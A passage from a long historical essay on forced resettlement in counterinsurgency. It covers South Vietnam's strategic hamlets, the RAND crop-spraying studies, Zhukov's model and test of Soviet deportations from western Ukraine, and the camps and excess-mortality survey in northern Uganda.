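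Charles de Gaulle returned to power in the crisis of May 1958. The historian Guy Pervillé, cited in Chemins de mémoire, believes that by June de Gaulle already thought Algeria would one day separate from France. Challe's offensive was meant to let him negotiate from strength, but the FLN still insisted on independence, which came in July 1962.

The camps played a small part in that outcome. De Montlibert says the French public soon forgot the scandal over Rocard's report, and torture and the bombing of Sakiet probably did more harm to France's reputation. But the camps had not won over the people in them, and once de Gaulle offered Algerians a vote on their future, France needed their consent more than control of their movements. In Malaya and Kenya, Britain could hand power to elected politicians who had kept their distance from the insurgents. France had no such partner in Algeria with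 enough support to make an agreement hold, so it negotiated with the FLN.

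## South Vietnam: the rise and collapse of the Strategic Hamlets

In early 1962, while France was negotiating its withdrawal from Algeria, South Vietnam set out to fortify most of its countryside. The government planned to finish 12,000 "strategic hamlets" by the end of 1963, whereas Malaya had built about 500 New Villages in two and a half years.

South Vietnam had existed only since 1954, when France lost its war against the communist-led Viet Minh and Vietnam split in two. Its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, depended on American aid. By late 1961 the communist insurgents, whom his government called the Viet Cong, had an estimated 25,000 regular soldiers and 17,000 guerrillas, according to *Strategic Hamlet Program, 1961-63*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the war. Scigliano, in *Vietnam*, judged that the communists had at least some influence over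 about 80 percent of the countryside at the start of 1962.

### The agrovilles

Vietnamese farmers had already been through several resettlement schemes. France had tried to create "secure zones" near the end of its war, and Diem's government had moved people to control suspects and protect supporters. According to the Pentagon Papers, all these efforts failed and angered the people they moved from their ancestral land and family graves.

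In 1959 Diem began building agrovilles, rural centres for 300 to 500 families. They were supposed to offer schools, clinics and electricity while keeping farmers away from the insurgents. Officials expected to put about half a million people into some 80 of them. Diem made the farmers build them without pay, reasoning that they paid little tax and had spare time between planting and harvest. Many farmers lost income because they had less time for their own work and a longer walk to their fields.

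In September 1960 Diem told the American ambassador, Elbridge Durbrow, that he would stop at about 20 agrovilles because they cost too much. Durbrow suspected that Diem's real worry was losing popular support. The government then tried smaller "agro-hamlets" of about 100 families, closer to the fields, and scheduled construction around the farming calendar. These became the model for the strategic hamlets, so many farmers had good reason to expect the new program to resemble the earlier ones.

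### Thompson's plan and Diem's programme

Diem asked for advisers who had fought insurgents elsewhere, and Britain sent Robert Thompson, who had been permanent secretary for defence in Malaya. In November 1961 Thompson gave Diem a plan for the Mekong Delta, the populous rice-growing region in the south. He wanted to start where the insurgents had few regular troops and spread outwards. Most people would stay where they were, in lightly guarded strategic hamlets. He planned more heavily fortified "defended hamlets", which required more relocation, for dangerous areas such as the Cambodian border.

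Thompson wanted police to work inside the hamlets while the army kept large insurgent units away. He aimed to win people's loyalty, so protection had to last long enough for services to follow. General Lionel McGarr, the chief American military adviser, thought that the plan was too slow and that it relied on a police force South Vietnam did not have. He preferred to begin by attacking an insurgent base in the jungle north-east of Saigon.

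Diem and his brother and adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu, had their own aims for the hamlets. The Americans were offering more aid in return for political reform, but Diem thought reform would bring down his government. He also feared his own generals, especially after a failed coup in 1960. The hamlets let him direct the war through province chiefs he had chosen, largely at American expense. Nhu, who drove the programme, wanted villagers to organise their own defence and contribute the labour and much of the money. The brothers expected villagers to become loyal after the government had established control, and presented the hamlets as part of a social revolution.

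These aims were compatible in theory. A finished hamlet would have a fence, an armed militia that could call for help, a working local administration and, eventually, better services. But a fence that protects villagers from insurgents also lets officials control the villagers, so it was hard to tell from the construction whose programme the government was carrying out.

The first big operation, Sunrise, began in March 1962 in Binh Duong, north of Saigon, where the government controlled only 10 of 46 villages. Thompson had recommended starting in a much safer area. Around Ben Cat, troops moved people into four hamlets away from their rice fields. The insurgents set ambushes on the road to these hamlets, attacked the hamlets repeatedly and controlled them by 1964. Thompson complained that Sunrise had also given the insurgents useful propaganda, because people assumed every strategic hamlet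 would involve the same upheaval.

Donnell and Hickey (1962), in *The Vietnamese Strategic Hamlets*, examined the social, economic, administrative and political sides of the hamlets for RAND, an American research institute. They suggested ways to improve the system but did not try to judge its direct military value.

### How many hamlets worked

By August 1962 the government said it had completed more than 2,500 hamlets and was working on as many again. It counted 3,235 at the end of the year, housing about 34 percent of the population, and 5,917 by April 1963. By those last two counts, it was finishing more than 20 hamlets a day.

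In *An Evaluation of the Strategic Hamlet/Province Rehabilitation Program*, Rufus Phillips (1963), the assistant director for rural affairs at the American aid mission, counted a hamlet as viable only if its people had both the will and the means to resist the insurgents. He reported a "sharp difference" between the number of viable hamlets and the official total. In May 1963, he wrote that the apparent progress in most of the Delta was "largely illusory".

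Long An, a province just south of Saigon, was one of the better cases. Phillips thought its leaders were capable, planned well and got on with the villagers, but he reported that only 30 percent of the hamlets deserved to be called complete. Another 30 percent provided minimum security, and the other 40 percent were hamlets "in name only". Phillips supported the programme and wrote that there was "every reason for optimism", so he had no obvious motive to make the province look bad.

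### Why the hamlets failed

In Long An, officials moved too many families too quickly, without enough preparation. According to *Strategic Hamlet Program*, a chapter listed by Perlego, the original idea was to build defences around existing hamlets, but the government forcibly relocated tens of thousands of villagers. Relocation was especially disruptive in the Delta, where houses stood far apart. Phillips found that officials in many parts of the region were moving people mainly to secure roads for the government.

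Much of the work also depended on the villagers' labour and often their money, and the government was late to compensate those it moved. On a visit to some hamlets with Phillips, the interior minister praised a province chief for moving people at no cost to the government. Phillips later learned that the chief had needed two companies of the Civil Guard, a paramilitary force, to keep the people from leaving. These guards were therefore unavailable to fight insurgents.

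In Long An, militia training and weapons had not kept up with hamlet construction, which Phillips considered the province's main problem. A fence without armed defenders would not stop an insurgent unit for long. In Malaya, police had protected each New Village while its Home Guard trained, but South Vietnam left much of that work to the army and part-time militiamen. Because the hamlets were spread across the country, the government could not concentrate its best troops around a few of them. Pockets of insurgents survived between the hamlets, even in areas that should have been safe.

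Some insurgents and their helpers were already inside the hamlets. ZNetwork quotes a critic of the programme who thought defences would obviously be useless if they "enclosed Viet Cong agents". Supporters inside could pass on information, recruit neighbours, or open a gate at night. Removing them required police intelligence, but the government was fencing new hamlets faster than it could investigate the residents.

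At least one communist agent, Pham Ngoc Thao, held a much higher position, as an officer who helped to run the programme. He is said to have pushed for rapid building in areas where the insurgents were strong. This may have made matters worse, but Diem's government already wanted to build quickly.

Phillips wrote that Saigon judged province chiefs almost entirely by how many hamlets they established, so they had a strong reason to exaggerate. According to *Strategic Hamlets*, officials hid the programme's problems from Diem because they wanted to please him, and the false figures misled the Americans too. The Americans were easy to mislead because they mostly checked the physical defences and insurgent activity nearby, and since building came first, any new fence counted as progress. In September 1963 two officials gave the National Security Council in Washington contradictory reports on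 how the war was going.

On 1 November 1963 generals overthrew Diem, and he and Nhu were killed. The new rulers did nothing to save the programme. Many villagers went back to their old homes or left for the cities, and others lived in hamlets the insurgents had taken.

The Pentagon Papers attribute the programme's collapse to rural hostility and to its close association with Diem and his brother Nhu, though poor construction can explain why individual hamlets fell. They also warn that reform might not have saved the programme, since farmers could have resisted even a well-run version. They give a verdict of "case not proved" on whether this approach to counterinsurgency could work.

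Long An had little to show for the effort three years later. Around the end of 1966, officials in its Can Giuoc district counted only 18 of 183 hamlets as secure, and the American advisers there doubted three of those. The low figure cannot be blamed on the strategic hamlets alone, because there had been a lot of fighting since then and the definition of a secure hamlet had changed.

### Were the hamlets hurting the insurgents?

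A minority of writers argue that the programme was working before the coup. *Strategic Hamlets* describes a spectacular improvement in South Vietnamese performance in 1962, when the government appointed more energetic commanders and assigned some of its best leaders to the hamlets. Troops patrolled more, operated more often at night and collected better intelligence.

Some of the evidence comes from the communists themselves. EncycloSearch quotes the CIA officer William Colby, who cited Wilfred Burchett, a journalist sympathetic to the insurgents, as saying that 1962 "belonged to the government". In captured documents and North Vietnamese radio broadcasts, the communists also treated the hamlets as an urgent problem and discussed how to fight them.

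This suggests that the hamlets at least worried the insurgents. As in Malaya in 1951, unfinished settlements could disrupt an insurgent movement even before they were secure. But the insurgents also faced better commanders and much more American aid in 1962, and their documents do not show whether the hamlets, the commanders or the aid hurt them most. By the summer of 1963, before the coup, the insurgents were already overrunning many hamlets while the government was preoccupied with Buddhist protests in the cities. The coup probably ended a programme that was already failing, though the hamlets in a few of the better provinces might have lasted longer without it.

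### Malaya and South Vietnam compared

| | Malaya | South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents | At most about 8,000 fighters, over 90 percent from the Chinese minority | About 42,000 by late 1961, not concentrated in one minority |
| External support | None | Supplies and direction from North Vietnam, with sanctuaries across the border |
| Settlement pattern | Squatters without legal title, mostly near the jungle edge | Farmers on ancestral land, often in scattered houses along waterways |
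| Money | A rubber and tin boom doubled revenue, and families received compensation | Too little funding, so villagers supplied labour and money |
| Administrators | An established civil service and a greatly expanded police force | Few experienced officials after the French left, and weak village police |

The first difference in the table affected most of the others. In Malaya the government could leave most Malay villages where they were, with a home guard and a nearby police station, and spend its money and staff on the squatters. South Vietnam had no comparable group to concentrate on. Its government tried to fortify the whole countryside at once, which would have strained a much richer and better-run state.

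External support for the insurgents probably mattered less to the collapse of 1963 than the internal problems that caused many hamlets to fail. But it would have limited what even good hamlets could achieve, because insurgents with supplies across the border could have survived the loss of some villages, as the Algerian insurgents survived in Tunisia.

### Destroying crops from the air

Food control in Malaya had depended on managing what people stored and carried. In South Vietnam, the United States and the Saigon government also tried to destroy food before anyone could harvest it. Aircraft began spraying crops with herbicide in 1962, and the area sprayed grew from 14,050 acres in 1964 to 113,335 acres in 1966. A separate, much larger programme aimed to strip leaves from forests where insurgents could hide.

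HistoryNet reports that American officials and commanders assumed spraying made life harder for the insurgents without harming local people much. Two RAND studies challenged both assumptions in 1967.

Russo (1967), in *A Statistical Analysis of the U.S. Crop Spraying Program in South Vietnam*, used interviews with 207 former insurgents, all prisoners or defectors, to estimate the average daily rice ration in 16 regions. It ranged from 441 to 875 grams. Russo then tested whether insurgents ate less where aircraft had sprayed more, and found no significant relationship. Three other things explained 94 percent of the variation between regions:

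R = −370 + 1,300x − 94 log₁₀ x + 752 log₁₀ p − 0.75d

Here R is the insurgents' ration in grams a day, x is the region's annual rice production in tonnes per person, p is the number of people per hectare of rice land, and d is the distance in kilometres to the border with Laos or Cambodia. Rations were larger in places that grew more rice or were closer to supplies abroad.

Russo used the equation to estimate how much spraying reduced the ration. In Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, spraying had destroyed about 23 percent of the 1966 crop. This reduces x from 0.147 to 0.113, which lowers the second term by about 44 grams and raises the third by about 11. The ration therefore falls by about 33 grams, or 5 percent.

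The equation fits suspiciously well. Russo tried many versions on only 16 regions, and some averages came from seven or eight people. He also assumed that a region that lost rice to spraying would behave like one that normally grew less. The result held up when he dropped the regions with the highest and lowest rations, and when he kept only the sprayed regions. But the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that rations fell by much less than the harvest.

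Betts and Denton (1967), in *An Evaluation of Chemical Crop Destruction in Vietnam*, calculated that the insurgents made up less than 2 percent of the population and needed no more than about 3 percent of its food. If spraying destroyed a tenth of the harvest, the insurgents could eat as before by raising their share of the remaining rice by about 11 percent. Even if it destroyed half, they would only have to double their share, to about 6 percent. The insurgents in Malaya had also needed only a tiny share of the rice, but the authorities there had tried to stop villagers from handing it over. Spraying in Vietnam left the insurgents free to take rice from people who now had less of it.

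Russo estimated that spraying destroyed 56,000 tonnes of rice in 1966 but deprived the insurgents of only 608 tonnes, or about 1 percent, so civilians bore nearly all of the loss. About 325,000 people had their crops sprayed, more than 500 for each tonne the insurgents lost. On average, each lost 470 grams of rice a day, roughly three-quarters of an insurgent's ration in the sprayed regions.

Betts and Denton examined 206 interviews with former insurgents and civilians. Most regular units had enough to eat, but some small units in the central highlands had serious food shortages, probably because of spraying. Of the interviewees who discussed blame, 88 percent said that villagers blamed the Americans or Saigon for the crop destruction, compared with 71 percent for bombing and shelling. More than half of the former insurgents had defected and depended on the Saigon government, so they had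 reason to play down how much villagers blamed it. Betts and Denton concluded that the crop destruction programme "may well be counterproductive".

### The military's objections

Scientific advisers to the American commander in the Pacific reached the opposite conclusion in December 1967. Their report, *Crop Destruction Operations in RVN during CY 1967* (Warren, Henry and Johnston, 1967), found that 98 percent of that year's missions had hit areas that were uninhabited or under insurgent control. All were in provinces that grew less rice than they needed, where the insurgents would find it harder to replace what they lost.

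They also collected reports of hunger from prisoners, agents and captured documents. In the An Lao valley, the daily ration had fallen to one cup of rice. A training school for insurgent assault troops sent back all but 10 of its 150 students because it could not feed them. Other units pulled soldiers from combat to carry food or plant plots too small for the larger spray aircraft to attack.

These reports are good evidence of local shortages, which Russo's regional averages could easily have missed. They also describe 1967, while the RAND data mostly covered earlier years. But Warren and colleagues selected reports of shortages without showing how typical those reports were. They also admitted that they knew of no insurgent operation that crop destruction had curtailed.

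Their estimate of the harm to civilians is hard to believe. They wrote that spraying could have directly affected only one civilian in 40,000, or about 420 people nationwide, but they also estimated that it had destroyed about 75,000 tonnes of rice that year. For both estimates to be true, insurgent soldiers would have had to grow almost all of that rice, yet RAND thought these soldiers produced only about a tenth of their own food.

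Thayer (1975), in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, reprints two articles in which Pentagon analysts considered the dispute. They first agreed with RAND that wholesale spraying was counterproductive. After the military objected, they accepted that it chose targets more selectively than RAND had assumed and that spraying worsened the insurgents' supply problems. But they still thought spraying could not deny food to a large unit that had several other ways to get it, and they noted that the American command had never systematically measured the programme's effect.

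By then the Pacific command had raised its estimate of the number of people affected to at most 62,000. The analysts thought this was still too low, because growing that much rice takes a lot of labour. They thought RAND's estimate of hundreds of thousands was probably correct. These farmers received no compensation, because Saigon regarded everyone in insurgent-controlled areas as Viet Cong. The analysts doubted that treating them all as permanent enemies was wise in the long term.

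## Western Ukraine under Soviet rule: a model of resettlement and a test of it

In Malaya, Kenya and South Vietnam, governments changed their policing, commanders and treatment of villagers at about the same time as they relocated people, so the effect of relocation is hard to isolate. The Soviet war against Ukrainian nationalists between 1943 and 1955 allows a closer comparison, because the secret police recorded thousands of attacks and operations district by district. Zhukov used these records to test a mathematical model of why governments resettle civilians and whether resettlement reduces violence.

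### The insurgents and the secret police

The Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN) began in 1929 in Polish-ruled western Ukraine. The Soviet Union annexed the region in 1939 and lost it to Germany in 1941. Late in 1942, followers of Stepan Bandera, who led one wing of the OUN, formed what became the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA). The UPA fought for an independent state. When the Red Army returned, it turned to guerrilla war against Soviet rule.

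*Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency* (Zhukov, 2007) cites a German estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 insurgents in May 1944, at least ten times as many as Malaya ever had. That year they moved freely across about a quarter of Ukraine, an area with more than 10 million people. They drew most of their support from villages, since first the Germans and then the Soviets held Lviv, the main city. The Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) also forced men to join and killed up to 40,000 ethnic Poles. Outside help was sporadic, and once the Red Army occupied eastern Europe, the insurgents had almost nowhere to retreat. They therefore depended heavily on local people, as the Malayan communists did.

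The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, ran the campaign against the insurgents. It had few informers at first, because the UPA killed people who cooperated with Soviet rule and left their bodies in public places. In January 1945 Ukraine's Communist leaders complained that troops and NKVD officers were burning huts and killing citizens who had no connection with the insurgents. Archival figures suggest that up to 76 percent of the 107,792 people the NKVD killed or captured in 1944 were unarmed. Some of them may have been supplying the UPA, but the high share suggests that the NKVD often could not tell insurgents from bystanders.

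### Quotas, secrecy and families

The Soviet authorities first deported "OUN families" in May 1941, stopped when Germany invaded, and resumed in 1944. They mainly targeted relatives of dead, arrested or active insurgents. Burds (2001), in *Gender and Policing in Soviet West Ukraine, 1944–1948*, finds that by the spring of 1944 the insurgents relied increasingly on women and girls for essential work. Deporting a fighter's family could therefore both punish him and remove people who were helping him.

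Party officials in Moscow set deportation quotas after considering how active the insurgents were in each area, how many people the destinations could take, and how many workers those places needed. Regional commanders then listed more families than the quota required. They kept a "reserve" of people with no connection to the insurgents, whom they could deport if they failed to find enough rebel families.

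The largest deportation, Operation West, began on 21 October 1947. Planning had started in May, according to *Deportation of Ukrainians in 1947 Operation West*. In September the Soviet government ordered the removal of 20,000 families to coal-mining regions, and the police took 26,644 families. Kozak (2015), in *Anniversary of mass deportation of population from western Ukraine to Siberia*, puts the number of people deported at 76,192, three-quarters of them women and children.

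In operations that month, the police classed between 32 and 59 percent of the deported households as families of suspected rebels. Even these figures probably overstate how selective the police were, because they often counted a family as rebel if it could not account for a missing man of military age. They also mistakenly deported families with relatives in the Red Army. Moscow justified the deportations partly as a fight against rich peasants, but Euromaidan Press cites Soviet statistics showing that peasants deported from the Drohobych region owned only one or two cows.

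The police kept each operation secret from district party leaders until five days beforehand, and from local activists until a few hours beforehand. Most operations started in the middle of the night. Few families could have moved away in advance, because Soviet citizens needed a police permit to live anywhere other than their registered home. By 1948, the authorities had caught two-thirds of the 12,877 deported Ukrainians who had tried to escape from exile.

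Because of this secrecy, Zhukov regards the deportations as brute force. A family that did not know it was on a list could not save itself by handing over a missing son. Kohut (2020), in *The Phenomenon of «Civilian Hostage» in the Deportation Practices*, describes the deportations as a form of hostage-taking. From August 1944 the police held families responsible for their relatives, and from May 1945 they held whole communities responsible for insurgent activity. Civilians saw Operation West as a response to the insurgents' actions. The two accounts are compatible, since villagers could learn from earlier deportations even if they had no warning of new ones.

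Zhukov reports that the authorities deported 266,206 people between 1944 and 1955, but Kohut's figures for the campaign against OUN families add up to 194,609 between 1944 and 1952. The larger total may include people deported on other grounds. Most deportees went to Siberia, the Soviet Far East or Central Asia, and many had to work in mines or on farms.

### How the model works

Zhukov's model divides people into government supporters, rebel supporters, and neutral civilians who want above all to be safe. Each side punishes people at a rate ρ. A share θ of that punishment, called the side's selectivity, hits its opponents, and the rest hits neutral civilians. A side therefore inflicts selective violence at the rate ρθ and harms neutral civilians at the rate ρ(1 − θ).

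With G for the government and R for the rebels, civilians cooperate with each side at these rates:

μG = 1 − ρRθR / (ρG + ρR)

μR = 1 − ρGθG / (ρG + ρR)

Supporting either side becomes less attractive as the other side punishes its supporters more accurately. If both sides rely only on punishment, the outcome depends on the selective violence ratio, ρGθG / ρRθR. The government can win if the ratio is above 1, and the rebels can win if it is below 1. A government with low selectivity can raise the ratio by punishing more people, but if the ratio stays below 1, most bystanders will turn to the rebels.

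Resettlement offers the government another way to win. Let d be the share of civilians who leave the conflict zone, and let α (alpha) be the support each side can raise without local people, such as conscripts from other regions or taxes collected elsewhere. If μ is the old rate of cooperation, the new rate is:

(1 − d)μ + α

Removing civilians reduces local support for both sides in the same proportion. The government gains because it has more outside support. If neither side had outside support, resettlement would shrink both sides and leave their relative strength unchanged.

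### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government punishes people at a rate of 10 with a selectivity of 0.2, and the rebels punish at a rate of 4 with a selectivity of 0.8. The government's selective violence is 2 and the rebels' is 3.2, so the ratio of government to rebel selective violence is about 0.63.

A neutral civilian faces harm of 8 from the government and 0.8 from the rebels, or 8.8 in total. A government supporter faces 3.2 and a rebel only 2, so joining the rebels is the safest choice. If the government relied on force alone, it would have to raise its punishment from 10 to 16 to make rebelling as dangerous as supporting it. That would also increase the harm it does to neutral civilians from 8 to 12.8.

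Now suppose the government removes 60 percent of civilians, and outside support is 0.3 for the government and 0.05 for the rebels. The table shows how each change affects the rates of cooperation, which can be higher than 1.

| | Government | Rebels | Government's rate divided by rebels' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 60 percent removed, no outside support | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
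| Outside support, nobody removed | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 60 percent removed, with outside support | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.55 |

The government starts behind, at 0.77 against 0.86, and ends ahead, at 0.61 against 0.39. In this example, outside support alone puts the government ahead, and removing civilians widens its lead.

These rates alone do not determine the equilibrium, the point at which the size of each group stops changing. The government could attract people faster than the rebels do and still lose, because in the example the rebels kill its supporters 1.6 times as fast as it kills theirs. If nobody dies of other causes, the government needs a cooperation rate more than 1.6 times the rebels'. Removing 60 percent of civilians gives a ratio of only 1.55, so the government would have to remove about 63 percent.

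### What the model assumes

The model works best for wars in which at least one side punishes people inaccurately. Zhukov's proof that neutrality is never the safest choice assumes that the two sides' selectivities add up to 1. If both sides had a selectivity of 0.9, neutrality would be the safest choice in the example, and civilians would have less reason to join either side.

In the online appendix, Zhukov also lets each side attract civilians with rewards, such as land. A government can then win with a ratio below 1 if its rewards are generous enough. But if it removes enough people, it can win even when the rebels punish more accurately and offer larger rewards. This helps explain why a government might choose deportation over reform.

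Some of the model's assumptions make resettlement look less useful than it might be. Everyone resettled in the model is a neutral civilian who could have joined either side, so the model leaves out any gain from deporting known rebel supporters. Other assumptions make resettlement look too useful. In the model, deportation does the government no political harm and gives nobody a new grievance, but an actual man who expected the police to come for him could join the insurgents instead.

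### The test

Zhukov collected records of 17,171 violent events, mostly from police and party reports but also from some insurgent documents. They include 6,190 rebel attacks and 10,981 government operations, 997 of which involved deportation. He grouped the events by week and district, with an average of about 22 villages per district. The Soviets used force in 5,208 of these district-weeks and deported people in 957.

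He estimated the government's selectivity as the share of rebels among the rebels and civilians it had killed in a district over the previous twelve weeks. For the rebels, he used the share of government forces among the people they had killed. As the model implies, the Soviets used deportation more often where they were less selective than the rebels. The probability that an operation involved deportation was 43 percent (95 percent interval: 35 to 50 percent) when the government was less selective than the rebels, and 17 percent (13 to 21 percent) when it was more selective.

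Districts with deportations were therefore unlike the others, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Zhukov estimated how likely deportation was in each district-week, using recent violence, selectivity, geography, local administration, the date and whether neighbouring districts were deporting people. He then tried to pair each deportation with an operation that had almost the same estimated likelihood of deportation but involved none. Only 160 of the 957 deportations had a close enough match, so his main results come from 320 district-weeks.

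| Average rebel attacks per district | Twelve weeks before | Twelve weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations without deportation | 1.61 | 1.72 | Up 7 percent |
| Operations with deportation | 1.72 | 1.05 | Down 39 percent |

The two changes differ by 46 percentage points, or about 0.8 attacks per district over twelve weeks. After also adjusting for remaining differences between the two groups, Zhukov estimated that deportation reduced the expected number of attacks by 47 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 24 to 63 percent.

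The appendix matches the districts in ten ways, some of which use all 957 deportations. All ten estimates show fewer attacks after deportation, ranging from 0.24 to 0.63 fewer per district, and none of the intervals includes zero. The method that made the two groups most alike gave a reduction of 0.34, about half the estimate from the method used for the main results. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

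In districts where the Soviets deported people, the reduction became clear only after about six weeks. Zhukov suggests that a burst of attacks after a deportation may at first hide its effect. This fits the idea that deportation angers people before insurgents feel the loss of support.

### Large effects from small removals

The average deportation in the data removed 123 people, or about 1 percent of a district's population, and the largest removed 8 percent. In the model, removing 1 percent of civilians lowers each side's rate of cooperation by no more than 1 percent. That could change the outcome of the war if the two sides were almost exactly balanced, but it can hardly explain why attacks fell by nearly half within twelve weeks. Repeated deportations would have added up, but even 266,000 deportees were less than 3 percent of the people living where the UPA had moved freely in 1944.

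The police may have removed people the insurgents especially depended on. Even an inaccurate list of rebel families probably contained more suppliers and messengers than a random list would have. If so, the effect came from separation, but the separation was more selective than the model assumes.

Fear may also have played a part. Villagers who saw their neighbours taken away had reason to stop helping the insurgents, and fighters may have held back to protect their own families. That would support Kohut's account of hostage-taking and make deportation partly a form of coercion. Large deportations also usually brought extra personnel into a district for up to a month, and their presence is another possible cause. The test cannot separate these explanations, so a government that relocated people without frightening them or sending more troops might see a smaller effect.

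Zhukov also found that fewer attacks followed larger deportations. Deportations of fewer than nine people per thousand were followed by an average of 1.5 attacks, compared with 0.75 for larger ones. This evidence is weaker because he did not match these cases or adjust for the year. In his main analysis, attacks fell by about a fifth each year, all else being equal. Operation West, in 1947, moved twice as many people as the deportations of the previous three years combined. The larger deportations may therefore have looked more effective partly because they came later, when the insurgency was already weaker.

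After larger deportations, government forces also made up a smaller share of the people the insurgents killed. The estimated share fell from 14 percent after a deportation of one person per thousand to 3 percent after one of 80 per thousand, which means that nearly all the people the insurgents still killed after the largest deportations were civilians. Zhukov takes the decline as a sign that the insurgents were losing control and information.

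### What the police records leave uncertain

The police wrote most of the records. An officer who had just carried out a deportation had reason to report that the district was now quiet. Officers could also make themselves look better by listing dead villagers as rebels, which would inflate the measure of the government's selectivity. The insurgents' documents provide some check on the police reports, but they make up only part of the data.

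The records also seem incomplete. If 957 district-weeks had an average of 123 deportees each, the data cover about 118,000 people, less than half of Zhukov's total. Some operations in the comparison group may therefore have involved unrecorded deportations, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

Matching can deal only with differences that Zhukov could measure, and he could not measure the number of troops stationed in a district or the quality of its informers. He tried several methods meant to allow for hidden differences, but their estimates ranged from about half an attack fewer to more than 20 fewer, in districts that averaged fewer than two attacks, so they do little to settle the question.

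The comparison may also miss attacks that moved elsewhere. If insurgents responded to a deportation by crossing into the next district, the first district would look calmer even though total violence had not changed. This would be a form of substitution, because the insurgents would be replacing the villages they had lost with new ones.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply to the mass deportations. In the average district-week with a deportation, the police were also deporting people in 36 percent of neighbouring districts, weighted by the quality of road links. Among the 160 matched cases, the figure was 17 percent. Operation West struck so many places at once that comparable districts without deportations would have been hard to find.

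Even if deportation did reduce attacks, other measures probably contributed much to the UPA's defeat. According to an article in the *Journal of Soviet and Post-Soviet Politics and Society*, NKVD operations had already forced the large insurgent units to break up by the turn of 1946. By Kohut's figures, about four-fifths of the deportations after 1944 came in 1947 or later, so those deportations cannot explain the breakup, though they may have helped against the small groups that remained. The Soviets also used land reform, amnesties, informers and local militias, which Statiev counts among the main tools of their campaign.

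### A harsher act by a less restrained state

People deported from western Ukraine to Siberia were too far away to bring food to the insurgents, whereas people in Malaya's New Villages could still carry rice to the jungle. The Soviet results therefore provide little evidence about the effectiveness of guarded villages. Poland used another method in 1947, scattering its Ukrainian minority so that, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, they would make up no more than a tenth of the population in any one place.

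Few governments could have done what the Soviet Union did. It could send people thousands of kilometres away within its own territory, and its residence permits made it hard for them to leave. It also had no elections or free press like those that made Britain's camps in South Africa a scandal. The test compares deportation with the same police force's other operations, which often killed bystanders, so it does not show whether deportation would have worked better than accurate policing, or than the compensation and services that Malaya's villagers eventually received.

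In an earlier study, Zhukov was more doubtful about the benefits of this freedom. The freedom let the Soviets control the population and collect information on a scale that a democracy could not, but it also encouraged excesses that often threatened to undermine the campaign. Officials relied too much on force and had few ways to learn from their mistakes.

Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Violence*, found that communities with more deportations in the 1940s were less likely to vote for "pro-Russian" parties decades later. The twelve-week test could not have captured this effect. Moscow had wanted to make western Ukraine a secure part of the Soviet Union. The deportations may have helped it suppress the insurgency while turning the survivors' communities against Russia for generations.

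## Northern Uganda and Myanmar: relocation by states with few resources

The armies of Uganda and Myanmar have mostly told villagers to walk, and threatened to shoot anyone who stayed, whereas the Soviet police deported people by train. Such an order costs a government almost nothing, so a poor state can issue it to a million people, but guarding, feeding and treating them afterwards costs far more.

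### The camps in northern Uganda

Yoweri Museveni's rebel army seized power in Uganda in 1986, and soldiers of the overthrown government fled home to the north to continue fighting. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), led by Joseph Kony, grew out of the revolts that followed among the Acholi people. According to Human Rights Watch's *Uprooted and Forgotten* (2009), the LRA had some popular backing at first but lost it in the early 1990s, when it began killing, mutilating and abducting civilians. From about 1994 it survived on support from Sudan, where it had its bases, while Uganda allegedly helped rebels in southern Sudan.

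In 1996 the Ugandan army began ordering rural Acholi into camps. By early 2002 more than 500,000 people in northern Uganda were displaced. That October the army gave everyone still living in the villages of the three Acholi districts 48 hours to move, and broadcast the order only by radio. By mid-2005 over 1.9 million people in the north were displaced, though other counts that year were nearer 1.5 million. About 1.1 million of the displaced were in the Acholi districts, where they made up at least 90 percent of the population.

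Most of the displaced people were still close to home, and Humanitarian Practice Network's *Poor, terrorised and internally displaced* notes that this was true even of those who had been away for years. But a curfew usually kept them inside the camps from three in the afternoon until nine the next morning, which left six hours a day to reach a field, work it and return.

The army justified the camps as protection, but it protected them badly. In February 2004 the LRA killed 330 people at Barlonyo camp in Lira district, many of them burned alive in their huts. Human Rights Watch found that soldiers guarding the camps raped women who went out for firewood or water, beat people who came back after curfew, and almost never faced prosecution. In most camps the army post was the only government presence apart from local councillors, whom the soldiers often intimidated. Human Rights Watch concluded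 that the government had no lawful basis for the displacement and then failed to provide the security it had promised.

### The mortality survey of 2005

In July 2005 the World Health Organization led a survey of deaths in the Acholi districts, with Uganda's health ministry and several aid agencies. Its coordinator, the epidemiologist Francesco Checchi, describes it in Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian interventions in Northern Uganda*. The researchers divided the region into strata, sampled each one, and estimated how many people had died since January. They then compared the death rate with the rate they would have expected in normal times:

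excess deaths = (observed rate − normal rate) × population × days

The observed rate was 1.54 deaths per 10,000 people a day. For children under five it was 3.18, according to *Lessons learnt from coordinating emergency health response during humanitarian crises*. Aid agencies use emergency thresholds of 1 for the whole population and 2 for children under five. For a population of 1.3 million, the overall rate implies about 39,000 deaths in the 28 weeks to mid-July.

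How many of those deaths were "excess" depends on the normal death rate, which nobody had measured in Acholi, so the researchers gave a range of 19,000 to 30,000. The upper figure implies a normal rate of roughly 0.4, and the lower one roughly 0.8. Newspapers repeated a number from near the top of the range, about 1,000 excess deaths a week. It appears in an August 2005 agency report, Sudan Tribune's *Disease and war kill nearly 30,000 in northern Uganda this year* (2005), which gives 28,283 excess deaths, 11,068 of them children under five.

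Malaria and AIDS were the leading causes of death. Violence accounted for 9.4 percent of deaths, or nearly 4,000 people, most of them killed outside the camps. So people were probably safer from the LRA inside a camp than outside, even though the camps were poorly guarded. But disease killed about ten times as many people as violence did, and overcrowding and dirty water helped it spread.

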